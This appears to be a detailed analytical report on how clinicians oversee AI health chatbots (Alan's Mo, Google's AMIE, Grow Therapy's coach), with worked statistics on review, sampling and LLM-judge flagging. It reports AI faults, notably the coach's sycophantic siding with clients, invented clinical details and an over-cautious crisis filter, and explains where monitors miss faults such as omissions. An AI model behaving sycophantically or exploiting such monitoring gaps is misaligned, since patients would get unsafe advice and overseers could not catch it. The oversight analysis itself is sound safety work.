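The GPs rated about 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively, rated 45 (3.6%) as poor and hid 3 (0.2%). This leaves about 1% unaccounted for, and the paper does not explain whether the GPs left some messages unrated.

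The hidden messages led to at most three takeovers. Doctors could also stop Mo without hiding anything, but the paper does not report how often they did, or how often they corrected Mo's advice when they wrote to the patient at the end. The correction rate would have been the best evidence of what the review added, because a message could be poor without being bad enough to hide.

Doctors also rated the 298 completed conversations, judging 95% good or excellent overall and finding no inaccuracies in 95%. They judged none dangerous overall, although one contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Alan nevertheless told the public that no conversation had raised safety concerns, "thanks to their supervision".

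The ratings are weak evidence of safety because they came from the same doctors who supervised the conversations. A doctor who overlooked a mistake during the conversation could easily overlook it again in the final review. One who noticed it later would have to record that a patient had received bad advice under their supervision. The researchers planted no errors and had no independent doctors check the ratings, so the share of mistakes the doctors caught is unknown. Alan also funded the study, and five of the six authors were Alan employees who received stock options.

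The 298 conversations exclude 42 that patients began with Mo but did not complete. The paper does not specify whether conversations that a doctor took over counted as incomplete. If they did, some of Mo's worst conversations would be missing from the ratings.

Doctors did not rate the conversations in the doctor-only group, so the study can't show whether Mo was more or less safe than a doctor working alone. Doctors made mistakes too. In one conversation that a patient rated poorly, the doctor reached a diagnosis too quickly and did not answer the patient's question.

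In a fairer test, independent doctors would read transcripts from both groups without knowing who wrote the replies. Researchers would also count the errors that the supervising doctors missed.

### No dangerous conversations in 298

Even if the ratings are correct, 298 conversations are too few to rule out a rare danger. Suppose that a share *p* of all such conversations are dangerous. The chance that 298 of them include no dangerous one is (1 − *p*)²⁹⁸. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

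(1 − *p*)²⁹⁸ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives 298 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / 298 ≈ 1.0%.

This shortcut is called the rule of three: if something has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Mo's true rate could therefore be as high as 100 dangerous conversations in every 10,000. Alan would need about 3,000 conversations, none of them dangerous, to lower that limit to 10 in every 10,000.

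The rule applies only when the count is zero. For the one conversation with potentially dangerous inaccuracies, the corresponding upper limit is about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that doctors recognise every dangerous conversation. If they recognise only a third, close to the catch rate in Biro's simulation, the 1% limit applies only to the dangerous conversations they recognise, and the limit for all dangerous conversations is about 3%.

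### Patients and problems left out

The patients who completed a conversation with Mo were young. Half were between 27 and 36, and the oldest was 63, so the 58-year-old man with prediabetes would have been one of the oldest. The researchers also excluded conversations with attachments, such as laboratory reports or photographs of a rash.

Mo was inactive in psychological emergencies. The paper does not list physical emergencies as a separate exclusion, but the study included too few conversations to show much about how Mo handles them.

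The filter for mental distress may also have missed at least one case. In the doctor-only group, a patient came to the chat in psychological distress, and the doctor neither redirected them nor offered them options. The software had judged every conversation in that group suitable for Mo, so it was only by chance that this patient was not offered the chatbot. The patient may have mentioned the distress only later in the conversation, but a filter that runs at the start would miss that too.

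### Did the doctors save time?

Lizée and colleagues did not measure how long doctors spent on either group of conversations, and they left the effect on workload to future research. Doctors had less to write when Mo answered the questions, but they had to rate every message, reread the whole conversation, fill in an assessment and write to the patient.

Suppose a doctor takes 20 seconds to read and rate each of four messages, 90 seconds to review the conversation and 60 seconds to write to the patient. That comes to 230 seconds, or nearly four minutes. On these invented figures, Mo would save time only in conversations that would otherwise take a doctor longer than that. The deadline could also interrupt the doctor several times during one conversation.

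The workload in the experiment was light. Mo sent an average of 60 messages a day, and Alan had 18 doctors on its chat team. If there were thousands of messages a day, the doctors might rush their reviews or miss the deadline.

### What Alan has changed since

Alan planned from the start to offer Mo to all its members and make it a "proactive health companion", according to HLTH's *Alan Unveils AI Health Assistant for 680K Insurance Members* (2024). According to *Researching AI products*, a post by a researcher at Alan, members were sharing skin pictures and laboratory results with Mo by November 2025. Their conversations with Mo also inspired a feature that follows up a few days later, which brings Mo closer to coaching.

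Alan's *Mo Beta Program Terms & Conditions* (13 March 2026) describe a different review procedure. A separate AI system checks each of Mo's replies and decides whether a health professional needs to look at it. Professionals also read a random sample of about 0.5% of the replies.

| | Experiment in 2024 | Terms of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that a person reviews | All | Flagged replies and about 0.5% at random |
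| Reviewer | GP | Health professional |
| Time limit | 15 minutes | Aim of 15 minutes from 7 am to midnight, 3 hours overnight |
| How the reviewer corrects Mo | Hides the message and takes over | Has Mo send a correction, or phones the member |
| Message from a doctor at the end | Required | Not mentioned |
| Mental health | Signs of distress sent to a person | Part of the service |

In 2024, a clinician reviewed every message from Mo. Under the new terms, clinicians supervise the system while software flags replies for their attention. Mo can therefore serve far more people, and clinicians can spend their time on the riskiest replies. But patients now depend on the software to detect danger, and the terms do not give its error rate.

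Suppose that 50 of Mo's next 10,000 replies are unsafe. Under the 2024 procedure, a doctor would have a chance to correct all 50. If the software flags 64% of them, the share of broad error types that Stanford's automated check found in draft replies, a professional will see 32. Each of the other 18 has only a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in the random sample, and the chance that the sample includes any of them is

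1 − 0.995¹⁸ ≈ 9%.

Alan's software may do much better than Stanford's, which had a different task. A 0.5% sample can help Alan find out. At some other companies, such as Grow Therapy, clinicians check larger samples of AI coaching conversations, which can help in the same way.

The 2024 results do not show how safe the new service is. Mo now runs partly on newer models, including GPT-5.1, which may make fewer mistakes. It also covers subjects that the experiment excluded, and most of its replies reach members without human review.

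Alan has also changed how it describes responsibility for Mo. In 2024, Mo worked "under the supervision and responsibility of the physicians" on the chat, according to Lizée and colleagues. Under the 2026 terms, Mo offers information, including suggestions for self-care and lifestyle changes, but no diagnoses or treatment recommendations. Members must accept "all risks associated with reliance on information provided by Mo", although Alan remains liable for death or injury caused by its gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

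## AMIE: advice held back until a doctor signs it

Mo's patients could read its advice before a doctor did. Google has tested the reverse with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that interviews and diagnoses patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a version called guardrailed AMIE, which questions the patient but withholds any diagnosis or advice until a physician approves it.

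They tested this version with actors playing patients. In a later study in Boston, a different version of AMIE talked to real patients while a physician watched every conversation live. Both studies concern diagnosis, not coaching, but a coaching service could use either kind of review.

### How guardrailed AMIE works

Guardrailed AMIE consists of three agents, each an LLM with its own instructions. All three use Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now well out of date.

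1. The dialogue agent asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. It forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. It then summarises the conversation, invites corrections and explains that a physician will review the case.
2. The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts.
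3. The note agent writes up the case under four headings: what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It then drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

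The physician can do the last step at any time, whereas Mo's doctors had 15 minutes to rate each message. Ten physicians helped design the screen, and all of them wanted easy access to the full transcript so they could see how AMIE had reached its conclusions.

K Health, an American virtual clinic, already divides the work similarly. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a chatbot conducts the first interview and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and licensed clinicians review the transcript and deal with the patient.

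### Most coaching would need approval

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own case or a recommendation tailored to the patient's needs and health goals. These recommendations include medicines, tests and referrals, as well as lifestyle changes.

Under this definition, a chatbot could ask the 58-year-old man with prediabetes how far he had walked. It could probably tell him that diabetes prevention programmes recommend 150 minutes of activity a week. It could not suggest a goal of 70 minutes of walking next week to allow for his sore knee, because that goal is tailored to him. A coaching service that adopted the rule would need approval for most of its advice. Without approval, it could only collect data, give general information and send reminders about approved plans.

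It is not always clear what counts as medical advice. In one conversation, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The rater did not consider this definite medical advice, but a coach might reasonably call it a recommendation.

To develop the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, agreeing 80% of the time. The researchers averaged the labels of the two students who agreed most. The software matched those averaged labels about 96% of the time, which still means roughly one mistake in every two conversations, although some would be false alarms that only delayed harmless remarks.

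### The simulated trial

The trial used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with a physician and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians were 20 early-career physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. They all communicated by text and had to follow AMIE's rule against giving advice.

Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the results, including the unedited and edited versions. The studies of nutritionists and eye surgeons described earlier had no ratings of unedited drafts, so this trial gives a much better idea of what the reviewers added.

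| Share of the 60 cases | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice during the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Independent raters judged the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

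AMIE did well, but the comparison put the human groups at a disadvantage. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they go, and they had no training in withholding them. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how these professionals perform in ordinary practice.

The acceptance rate of 93.3% includes heavily edited messages. On average, the reviewers thought 40% of the sections they read needed changes that were likely to matter clinically. They most often wanted to change the plan.

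Reviewing a case from AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving would be smaller if the physician had to consult every patient whose message was not accepted. If each of those consultations took the usual time, the average time per case, as a share of a full consultation, would be

0.60 + 0.067 × 1 ≈ 0.67.

The saving would then be about a third. The comparison is also with typed consultations, and a physician who could talk to the patient might finish sooner.

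### One message before and after review

The researchers print one case in full. A 47-year-old woman had burning stomach pain and took ibuprofen for headaches. Towards the end of the interview, she mentioned vomit that looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding. AMIE acknowledged that this could be significant. When she asked whether she might have cancer, it replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would email her instructions.

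AMIE's draft message recommended an urgent camera examination of the patient's stomach, a drug to reduce acid and a change of diet. The reviewing physician added that she should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned or if she noticed blood or severe pain. This was a valuable correction, because most physicians in Biro's simulation let through drafts that missed an urgent problem.

When editing the message, the physician also failed to add that she should stop taking ibuprofen, which can cause stomach ulcers and make them bleed.

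The case also shows that requiring approval before delivery can delay urgent advice. The woman left the conversation without being told when to go to hospital, and would not have found out until a physician opened her case. A service could reduce this risk by letting the chatbot send standard emergency warnings without approval and alert a clinician at once.

### Did the physicians' edits help?

The reviewers corrected invented details and often added advice to seek more urgent care, but the independent raters saw no overall improvement. Edits failed to improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of AMIE's cases (coincidentally the same as the acceptance rate), including the 21.7% of cases where they made it worse.

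Edits therefore improved 4 of the 60 cases, worsened 13 and left 43 about the same. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. It is plausible that the edits did some harm, but far from certain.

The raters also judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was not enough information to send one. In the treatment plans, edits tended to make AMIE's recommendations for tests worse and its recommendations for follow-up better.

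### Testing the explanations

The rating scales covered both accuracy and escalation, although Vedadi and colleagues suggest that they missed some of the reviewers' most useful work, such as removing invented details and adding escalations. A more convincing version of this argument is that accuracy scores had little room to rise, because fewer than 1% of the accuracy ratings for AMIE's unedited notes were negative. The researchers themselves found invented or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5%, similar to the rates in the human groups. The raters had probably overlooked many of these details or thought them unimportant, in which case correcting them would not raise the score.

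The reviewers had no training in the task and could only send a message or request a follow-up. In interviews, seven asked for more options, such as phoning the patient, scheduling tests or calling an ambulance. These limits may have made their reviews less useful, but the same reviewers faced them when reviewing drafts written by people, and they improved those drafts more often.

The different aims of reviewers and raters explain more. AMIE's notes were much longer than the human ones, and reviewers often shortened them or deleted the reasons for a diagnosis. Reviewers were also thinking about other readers, including colleagues and billing staff. An edit that made a note quicker to read could seem to make it worse to someone rating its medical content.

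The researchers also mention regression towards the mean, in which drafts that score unusually well once tend to score lower the next time, even if nobody changes them. AMIE's drafts started with higher scores, so those scores could have fallen by chance alone. A second panel could test this by rating the unedited drafts again. If the scores fell just as much, the edits would not explain the drop.

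There is also a simple arithmetical reason why good drafts are hard to improve. Suppose that a share *a* of drafts have the right diagnosis, that a reviewer corrects a wrong one with probability *f*, and that the reviewer spoils a right one with probability *b*. The change in the share of correct diagnoses is

(1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *b*.

The table shows the same hypothetical reviewer checking AMIE's drafts and the physicians' drafts. It uses the trial's figures for correct diagnoses as the accuracy before review. The reviewer corrects 20% of wrong diagnoses and changes 5% of right ones to wrong ones.

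| Per 100 drafts | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 18.3 | 46.7 |
| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Right diagnoses spoiled | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Net change in correct diagnoses | −0.4 | +6.7 |

A reviewer would have to be about 4.5 times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis in AMIE's drafts as to spoil a right one (0.817 / 0.183) just to keep accuracy the same. For the physicians' drafts, the ratio is only 1.1. Equally skilled reviewers could therefore improve the physicians' drafts but not AMIE's, which is roughly what happened in the trial. As models improve, reviewers will find it even harder to raise average quality.

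Another reason for review, besides average quality, is to catch dangerous errors. An average counts each case equally, but telling a bleeding patient when to go to hospital could matter more than slightly better lists of diagnoses in several other cases. The trial did not measure how many dangerous errors the reviewers caught. The researchers report that reviewers consistently corrected invented details, but they did not insert any to test this and give no catch rate.

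### AMIE with real patients in Boston

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested another version of AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment they had booked for a new, non-emergency problem.

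This version did not wait for approval. At the end of the conversation, it told patients about possible diagnoses and, if they asked, about next steps to discuss with their clinician. For safety, the researchers relied on live monitoring. One of seven physicians watched each conversation through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
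- serious distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

Although no chats were stopped, supervisors still made corrections. After each chat, the supervising physician talked to the patient and was supposed to correct any errors. Brodeur and colleagues report three remarks by supervisors during or after the chats. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. *The Lancet* later published the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took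 medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats.

Physicians who had not supervised a conversation also rated it, unlike in Alan's study of Mo. Three of them read each transcript, and their typical rating for accuracy was favourable in every case they could judge. This is reassuring, but the mistake about the operation shows that a conversation with a factual error can still be rated well.

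### Who was left out

Brodeur and colleagues could not test whether AMIE would send a patient to hospital in an emergency, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care and nobody in the study turned out to need it.

They also excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health. Two further patients with concerns related to pregnancy or mental health were identified only after they had started a chat, because the reason recorded for their appointment did not match what they wanted to discuss. A coaching service that relies on a form to exclude people with eating disorders could have the same problem.

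Patients also needed good enough English and a laptop or desktop computer, since the supervisor had to see their screen. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Because they knew a physician was watching, they may have been less likely to challenge AMIE with false information from the internet or press it for unsafe advice.

### What the clinicians knew that AMIE didn't

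AMIE included the final diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 88 of the 98 cases in which the patient attended the appointment, and ranked it first in 55. Evaluators who did not know whether the diagnoses came from AMIE or from the clinicians who saw the patients found no significant difference in overall diagnostic quality.

The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, which the patients never saw. Evaluators also rated 2 of AMIE's 98 plans unfavourably for safety, compared with none of the clinicians' plans, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

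The clinicians had medical records, could examine patients in person, and in many cases had read AMIE's transcript. In the simulated trial, reviewers had only the transcript that AMIE had already analysed, which may be another reason their edits added so little.

AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations whether or not its diagnosis was right, and the researchers found no link between confidence and accuracy. A service that sent doctors only the cases in which AMIE's confidence was low could therefore miss many of its mistakes.

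### The labour cost of live and delayed review

Live monitoring takes a lot of physicians' time. In Boston, a physician attended the whole chat and the discussion afterwards, and some patients needed help logging in and sharing their screen. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly or had many medicines to list. Each patient then saw another clinician at the appointment.

Neither study reports the timing data needed for a direct comparison. Suppose a typed consultation takes 20 minutes with either a physician or AMIE, and the discussion after a monitored chat takes 5 minutes.

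| | Physician's time per patient | Time for 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Physician conducts the consultation | 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| Physician reviews AMIE's case later, with a full consultation in 6.7% of cases | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Physician watches AMIE live and talks to the patient afterwards | 25 minutes | 42 hours |

On these figures, live monitoring takes nearly twice as long as delayed review and longer than doing the consultation without AMIE. It makes sense for an early safety study but not as a way to save labour. Watching several chats at once would save physicians time, but they might notice less in each.

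With live monitoring in Boston, patients could read a bad reply as soon as it appeared, but a physician could correct it moments later.

Delayed review can fail if nobody makes time for it. Clinicians in Boston were supposed to receive the transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read it. The system was not connected to the clinic's electronic records, so staff had to email the transcripts. AMIE did not need clinicians' approval, so these patients had already heard about possible diagnoses that their clinician had not seen. They would have been left without advice if approval had been required.

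In coaching, the time needed for review depends heavily on how often the advice changes. Jimison's coaches spent 3 minutes 14 seconds on each drafted message. At that speed, one coach could approve a weekly message for each of 200 clients in about 11 hours a week, but daily messages would take about 75 hours. A service could instead have the coach approve a weekly plan and let the software send daily reminders that stay within it.

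Even delayed review is demanding. The seven reviewers interviewed after the simulated trial found editing mentally tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long. Shorter notes would help if they kept the facts a reviewer needs to spot a mistake.

### Later trials

Google has since tested AMIE on care that continues over several visits, which is closer to coaching. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in 2026, compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated cases. Specialists rated AMIE's reasoning about treatment as no worse than the physicians' and its plans as more precise. Because the study compared AMIE with physicians, it does not show what a physician's review would add. Palepu (2026) describes another simulated study, which used video, in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video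 consultation capabilities*.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger trial with real patients, in partnership with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Gamble (2026) reported on it in February in *Google Study To Examine Conversational AI's Impact on Virtual Care Workflows*. Google has since said that the study has started, but does not appear to have published any results. A randomised trial could compare AI-assisted care with ordinary care, which the Boston study could not do because it had no comparison group. To show whether physicians' approval makes patients safer, the trial would also need to record what AMIE proposed, what the physicians changed and what happened to the patients.

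## Grow Therapy: clinicians check a sample of AI coaching conversations

Alan moved from having doctors review every message to having health professionals read flagged replies and a small random sample. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, oversees its AI coach in much the same way. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how this worked in 352,649 conversations over ten months. They argue that reviewing every output is impractical and may make patients less safe.

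The coach is an LLM chatbot in Grow's phone app. Clients use it between therapy sessions to practise skills, think through a problem or choose topics for the next appointment. It deals with mental health rather than diet or exercise, but its repeated support for changing habits is close to health coaching. Smalley writes in *Building coach*, an article on Grow's engineering blog, that only adults with a current or recent therapy appointment can use it. Grow does not offer it in Illinois, Maine or Nevada, and Illinois and Nevada are among the states with laws restricting AI chatbots in mental health care.

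### The argument against reviewing every output

One argument for checking only a sample is that the coach held about 1,160 conversations a day on average. If each took three minutes to read, a clinician would need 58 hours to get through one day's conversations. Having clinicians approve each reply in advance would also make clients wait, and much of the coach's value is that it answers immediately and outside office hours.

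The reading need not fall on a central team, though. Scult and colleagues report that more than half of Grow's clinicians have at least one client who uses the coach, which makes at least 12,500 clinicians. If they shared the conversations equally, each would have

352,649 / 12,500 ≈ 28

to read in ten months, or about three a month. At three minutes each, that is less than ten minutes' reading a month. Some therapists would have far more, and somebody would have to pay for their time. Still, reading every conversation afterwards looks feasible at this scale, and a therapist knows things about the client that a central reviewer does not.

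Scult and colleagues also write that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. As AI improves, its errors become rarer, so the reviewer spends less time exercising clinical judgement and more time waiting for something to go wrong. They conclude that a clinician who reads hundreds of conversations may miss the few that matter.

### Does the vigilance research apply to transcripts?

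For the 30-minute limit, Scult and colleagues cite the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied British radar operators during and after the Second World War. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) explain that radar operators were detecting fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. Mackworth had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

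Reading a transcript differs from watching Mackworth's clock. The clock hand's jump was over in a moment, while a bad reply stays on the screen, and clinicians can usually set their own pace and take breaks. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* compares watching the clock to proofreading, where a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence but harder to spot in a long text. The comparison illustrates the idea but doesn't test it on people reading transcripts.

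Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied reading mammograms, a task that shares some of these features. They analysed the work of 360 experts who screened about 1.07 million women in England, 0.82% of whom had a cancer that screening detected. The experts' detection rate did not fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a long break, which took most of them more than two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms as they went on, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman.

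The researchers think that self-pacing, freely chosen breaks and images that stay on the screen may explain the difference from Mackworth's results. A similar study in Norway found a small fall in detected cancers, so the question is not completely settled even for mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against applying vigilance theory to real work without testing it there, and against assuming that their own result holds for other tasks. Coaching conversations differ from mammograms because a fault may build up over many messages, and there is no biopsy to show later what the reader missed.

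The claim about rarity has better support, although from different research. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, describes experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one and looked at fewer objects in each image. Clinicians who rarely see a bad conversation could plausibly miss a larger share of them too.

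But this effect depends on how common the faults are, not on how many conversations a clinician reads. Faults are as rare in a random sample as in the full set, so their rarity is a reason to flag suspicious conversations rather than sample at random.

Poor attention also doesn't make full review worse than partial review. Clinicians who read everything and notice 30% of faults find 30% of the total, while those who read a random 5% and notice 80% of the faults in it find only 4%. Full review could still reduce safety if it made everyone else careless, but Scult and colleagues did not test this.

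### How the three layers work

Grow's clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions before any client used it. The coach is meant to help clients reflect and practise skills. It must not diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan, guide clients through trauma or handle a crisis. If a client asks about any of these, it is supposed to refer them to their therapist or another suitable service.

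Grow then tests each new version with simulated clients. In one scenario, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking too much of a prescribed medicine. This tests whether the coach recognises the danger in what began as a routine conversation. Another LLM, the judge, scores these conversations for qualities such as empathy, safety and willingness to challenge the client. Testers also try to trick the coach into abandoning its instructions. Before launch, therapists tried the coach and Grow ran a pilot with clients.

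A second layer operates during each conversation. When a client sends a message, one LLM writes a reply while another checks the message for signs of danger, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, domestic violence and medical emergencies. If it finds nothing serious, the client gets the reply. For moderate concerns, the coach asks follow-up questions and suggests sources of help. For serious ones, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, and alerts the therapist.

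This safety model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, so it might not flag bad advice given to a calm client. The main check on the advice is the third layer, in which the judge scores every conversation and clinicians read some of them.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | Each client message, before the reply appears | Can pause the chat and alert the therapist |
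| LLM judge | Every conversation, including the coach's replies | A score that helps decide what clinicians read |
| Grow's clinicians | Safety alerts, low scores, unusually long chats and a random sample | Changes to the instructions, safety thresholds and judge |
| Client's therapist | Any chat the client has not made private, and safety alerts | Can switch the coach off or back on |

In this arrangement, Grow's clinicians are on the loop.

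### What the therapist can see and do

By default, therapists can read a summary of each client's conversations and every message, before or during a session, according to Grow Therapy's help page *Coach*. A therapist can also disable the coach for one client or, according to Scult and colleagues, for all their clients. After the software pauses a conversation, the therapist reviews what happened and decides whether the client can use the coach again. Smalley says Grow's own clinicians can also restore access if the pause was a false alarm.

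The therapist also decides which clients should use the coach. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* warns that the coach may be unsuitable for people with active psychosis, a severe crisis or difficulty with boundaries in therapy, among others. These exclusions resemble those in the Sweetch trial, but at Grow Therapy a professional who knows the client can apply them at any time.

Nobody at Grow watches conversations live, and the therapist might not see the alert in their online portal for hours. In an emergency, the client therefore has to use the crisis resources on the screen. Clients can also turn on a private mode, which hides their messages from the therapist unless the software detects a safety concern. If the software misses a concern, the therapist cannot see the messages and catch it.

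### Two faults that clinicians found

Grow's clinicians read conversations and found that the safety model was sending people to crisis services when they described symptoms of panic. This interrupted conversations with clients who were distressed but not in danger. Grow had chosen to make the model cautious, and Smalley writes that the company would rather frustrate a client occasionally than miss a crisis. But a client who loses access after describing a panic attack may be less frank next time.

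Grow adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced needless interruptions without weakening the detection of real danger, but they give no figures for either. Those figures matter because a less sensitive alarm usually misses more real danger, and panic symptoms such as chest pain and breathlessness can also be signs of a medical emergency.

The coach's other fault was siding with clients against people in their lives. It accepted and reinforced their descriptions of a partner or friend when it should have helped clients consider their own part in the conflict. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Scult and colleagues illustrate it with an invented conversation in which a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The chatbot agrees that the friend is "not your problem to fix" and suggests keeping a distance. Each reply sounds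 supportive, so a clinician who checked the replies one at a time might well approve them all.

The team traced the fault partly to the coach's memory. Over many messages, the coach took in more of the client's view of the situation and increasingly echoed it. When the team reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model could use, its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved.

This was a good use of sampling, because one change could improve thousands of later conversations. But a shorter memory might cause different mistakes in health coaching. If the 58-year-old man with prediabetes mentioned his sore knee early on, a coach that had lost that message could recommend brisk walking.

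### What a random sample can find

Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a particular fault. If clinicians read 500 at random, the chance that they see at least one example is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

They would probably miss the fault, although at that rate it would occur in about 350 of Grow's 352,649 conversations. They would have to read about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one with the fault. If a clinician recognises the fault in only half the conversations that have it, the chance of finding it in 500 readings falls to about 22%.

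Flagging can improve these odds. Scult and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations that the judge had flagged as in unflagged ones. Suppose the judge flags 10% of conversations and the same fourfold difference applies to the fault in the example. If the rate among unflagged conversations is *u*, then

0.10 × 4*u* + 0.90 × *u* = 0.001,

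so *u* ≈ 0.00077 and the rate among flagged conversations is about 0.0031. Reading 500 flagged conversations now gives a 79% chance of seeing the fault.

The flagged group would still contain only 31% of the faulty conversations (0.10 × 0.0031 / 0.001). The other 69% would be among the unflagged ones because there are so many of them. The fourfold figure therefore shows that flagging directs clinicians to worse conversations, but not that it finds most of the bad ones. Determining that would also require the share of conversations that the judge flags, which Scult and colleagues do not report. They also do not mention whether reviewers could see the judge's score, which might have influenced their ratings.

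### When the checking software has the same blind spot

Flagging works only if the judge can recognise the fault. If the coach sides with a client against a friend and the judge mistakes this for empathy, it gives the conversation a good score. The table compares four ways of choosing 500 conversations. In the last column, the judge never flags the fault, so every conversation with the fault is in the unflagged 90%.

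| Conversations that clinicians read | Chance of seeing the fault if flagged chats have it four times as often | Chance if the judge never flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random from all | 39% | 39% |
| 500 flagged | 79% | 0% |
| 400 flagged, 100 unflagged | 73% | 11% |
| 250 flagged, 250 unflagged | 62% | 24% |

Adding some random unflagged conversations to the review has little downside when the judge works well, and it is the only way to find faults that the judge cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation based on an American food assistance programme, produced a similar pattern. When the simulated AI detected 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met the accuracy target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, but only from 27 to 25 if they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary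 review.

LLM judges often miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of medical consultation notes that differed by a single error and measured how often they scored the faulty note lower. Random guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

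Rewording the instructions or combining several votes did not solve the problem. The judges did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as other errors. Human readers may therefore be most useful for finding omissions.

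The same problem could arise in coaching conversations, although some omissions may be easier for a judge to detect there than in medical notes. For example, a client might mention doubling a dose, and the coach might respond with a sound breathing exercise. Nothing in the reply would be false, so the judge would have to detect that the coach never mentioned the dose.

Grow's automated checks could miss the same faults. Smalley explains that the same judge scores simulated conversations before release and real ones afterwards, so a fault it cannot detect could pass both tests. Scult and colleagues call the safety model independent, but this may mean only that it runs separately. Grow Therapy names OpenAI and Anthropic among its AI suppliers but does not say which models the coach and its checkers use. Even models from different companies can make some of the same mistakes. Grow reduces the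 risk by comparing the judge's scores with clinicians' ratings, but has not published how closely they agree.

### What Grow has not reported

Scult and colleagues did not compare their method with full review, so their account shows that sampling can find faults but not that it is safer. They also don't report how many conversations clinicians read, so readers can't use the calculation above to estimate how common a fault could be and still go unnoticed. Grow Therapy describes the reading as routine in other documents, but its help page tells therapists that staff may review messages "on rare occasions".

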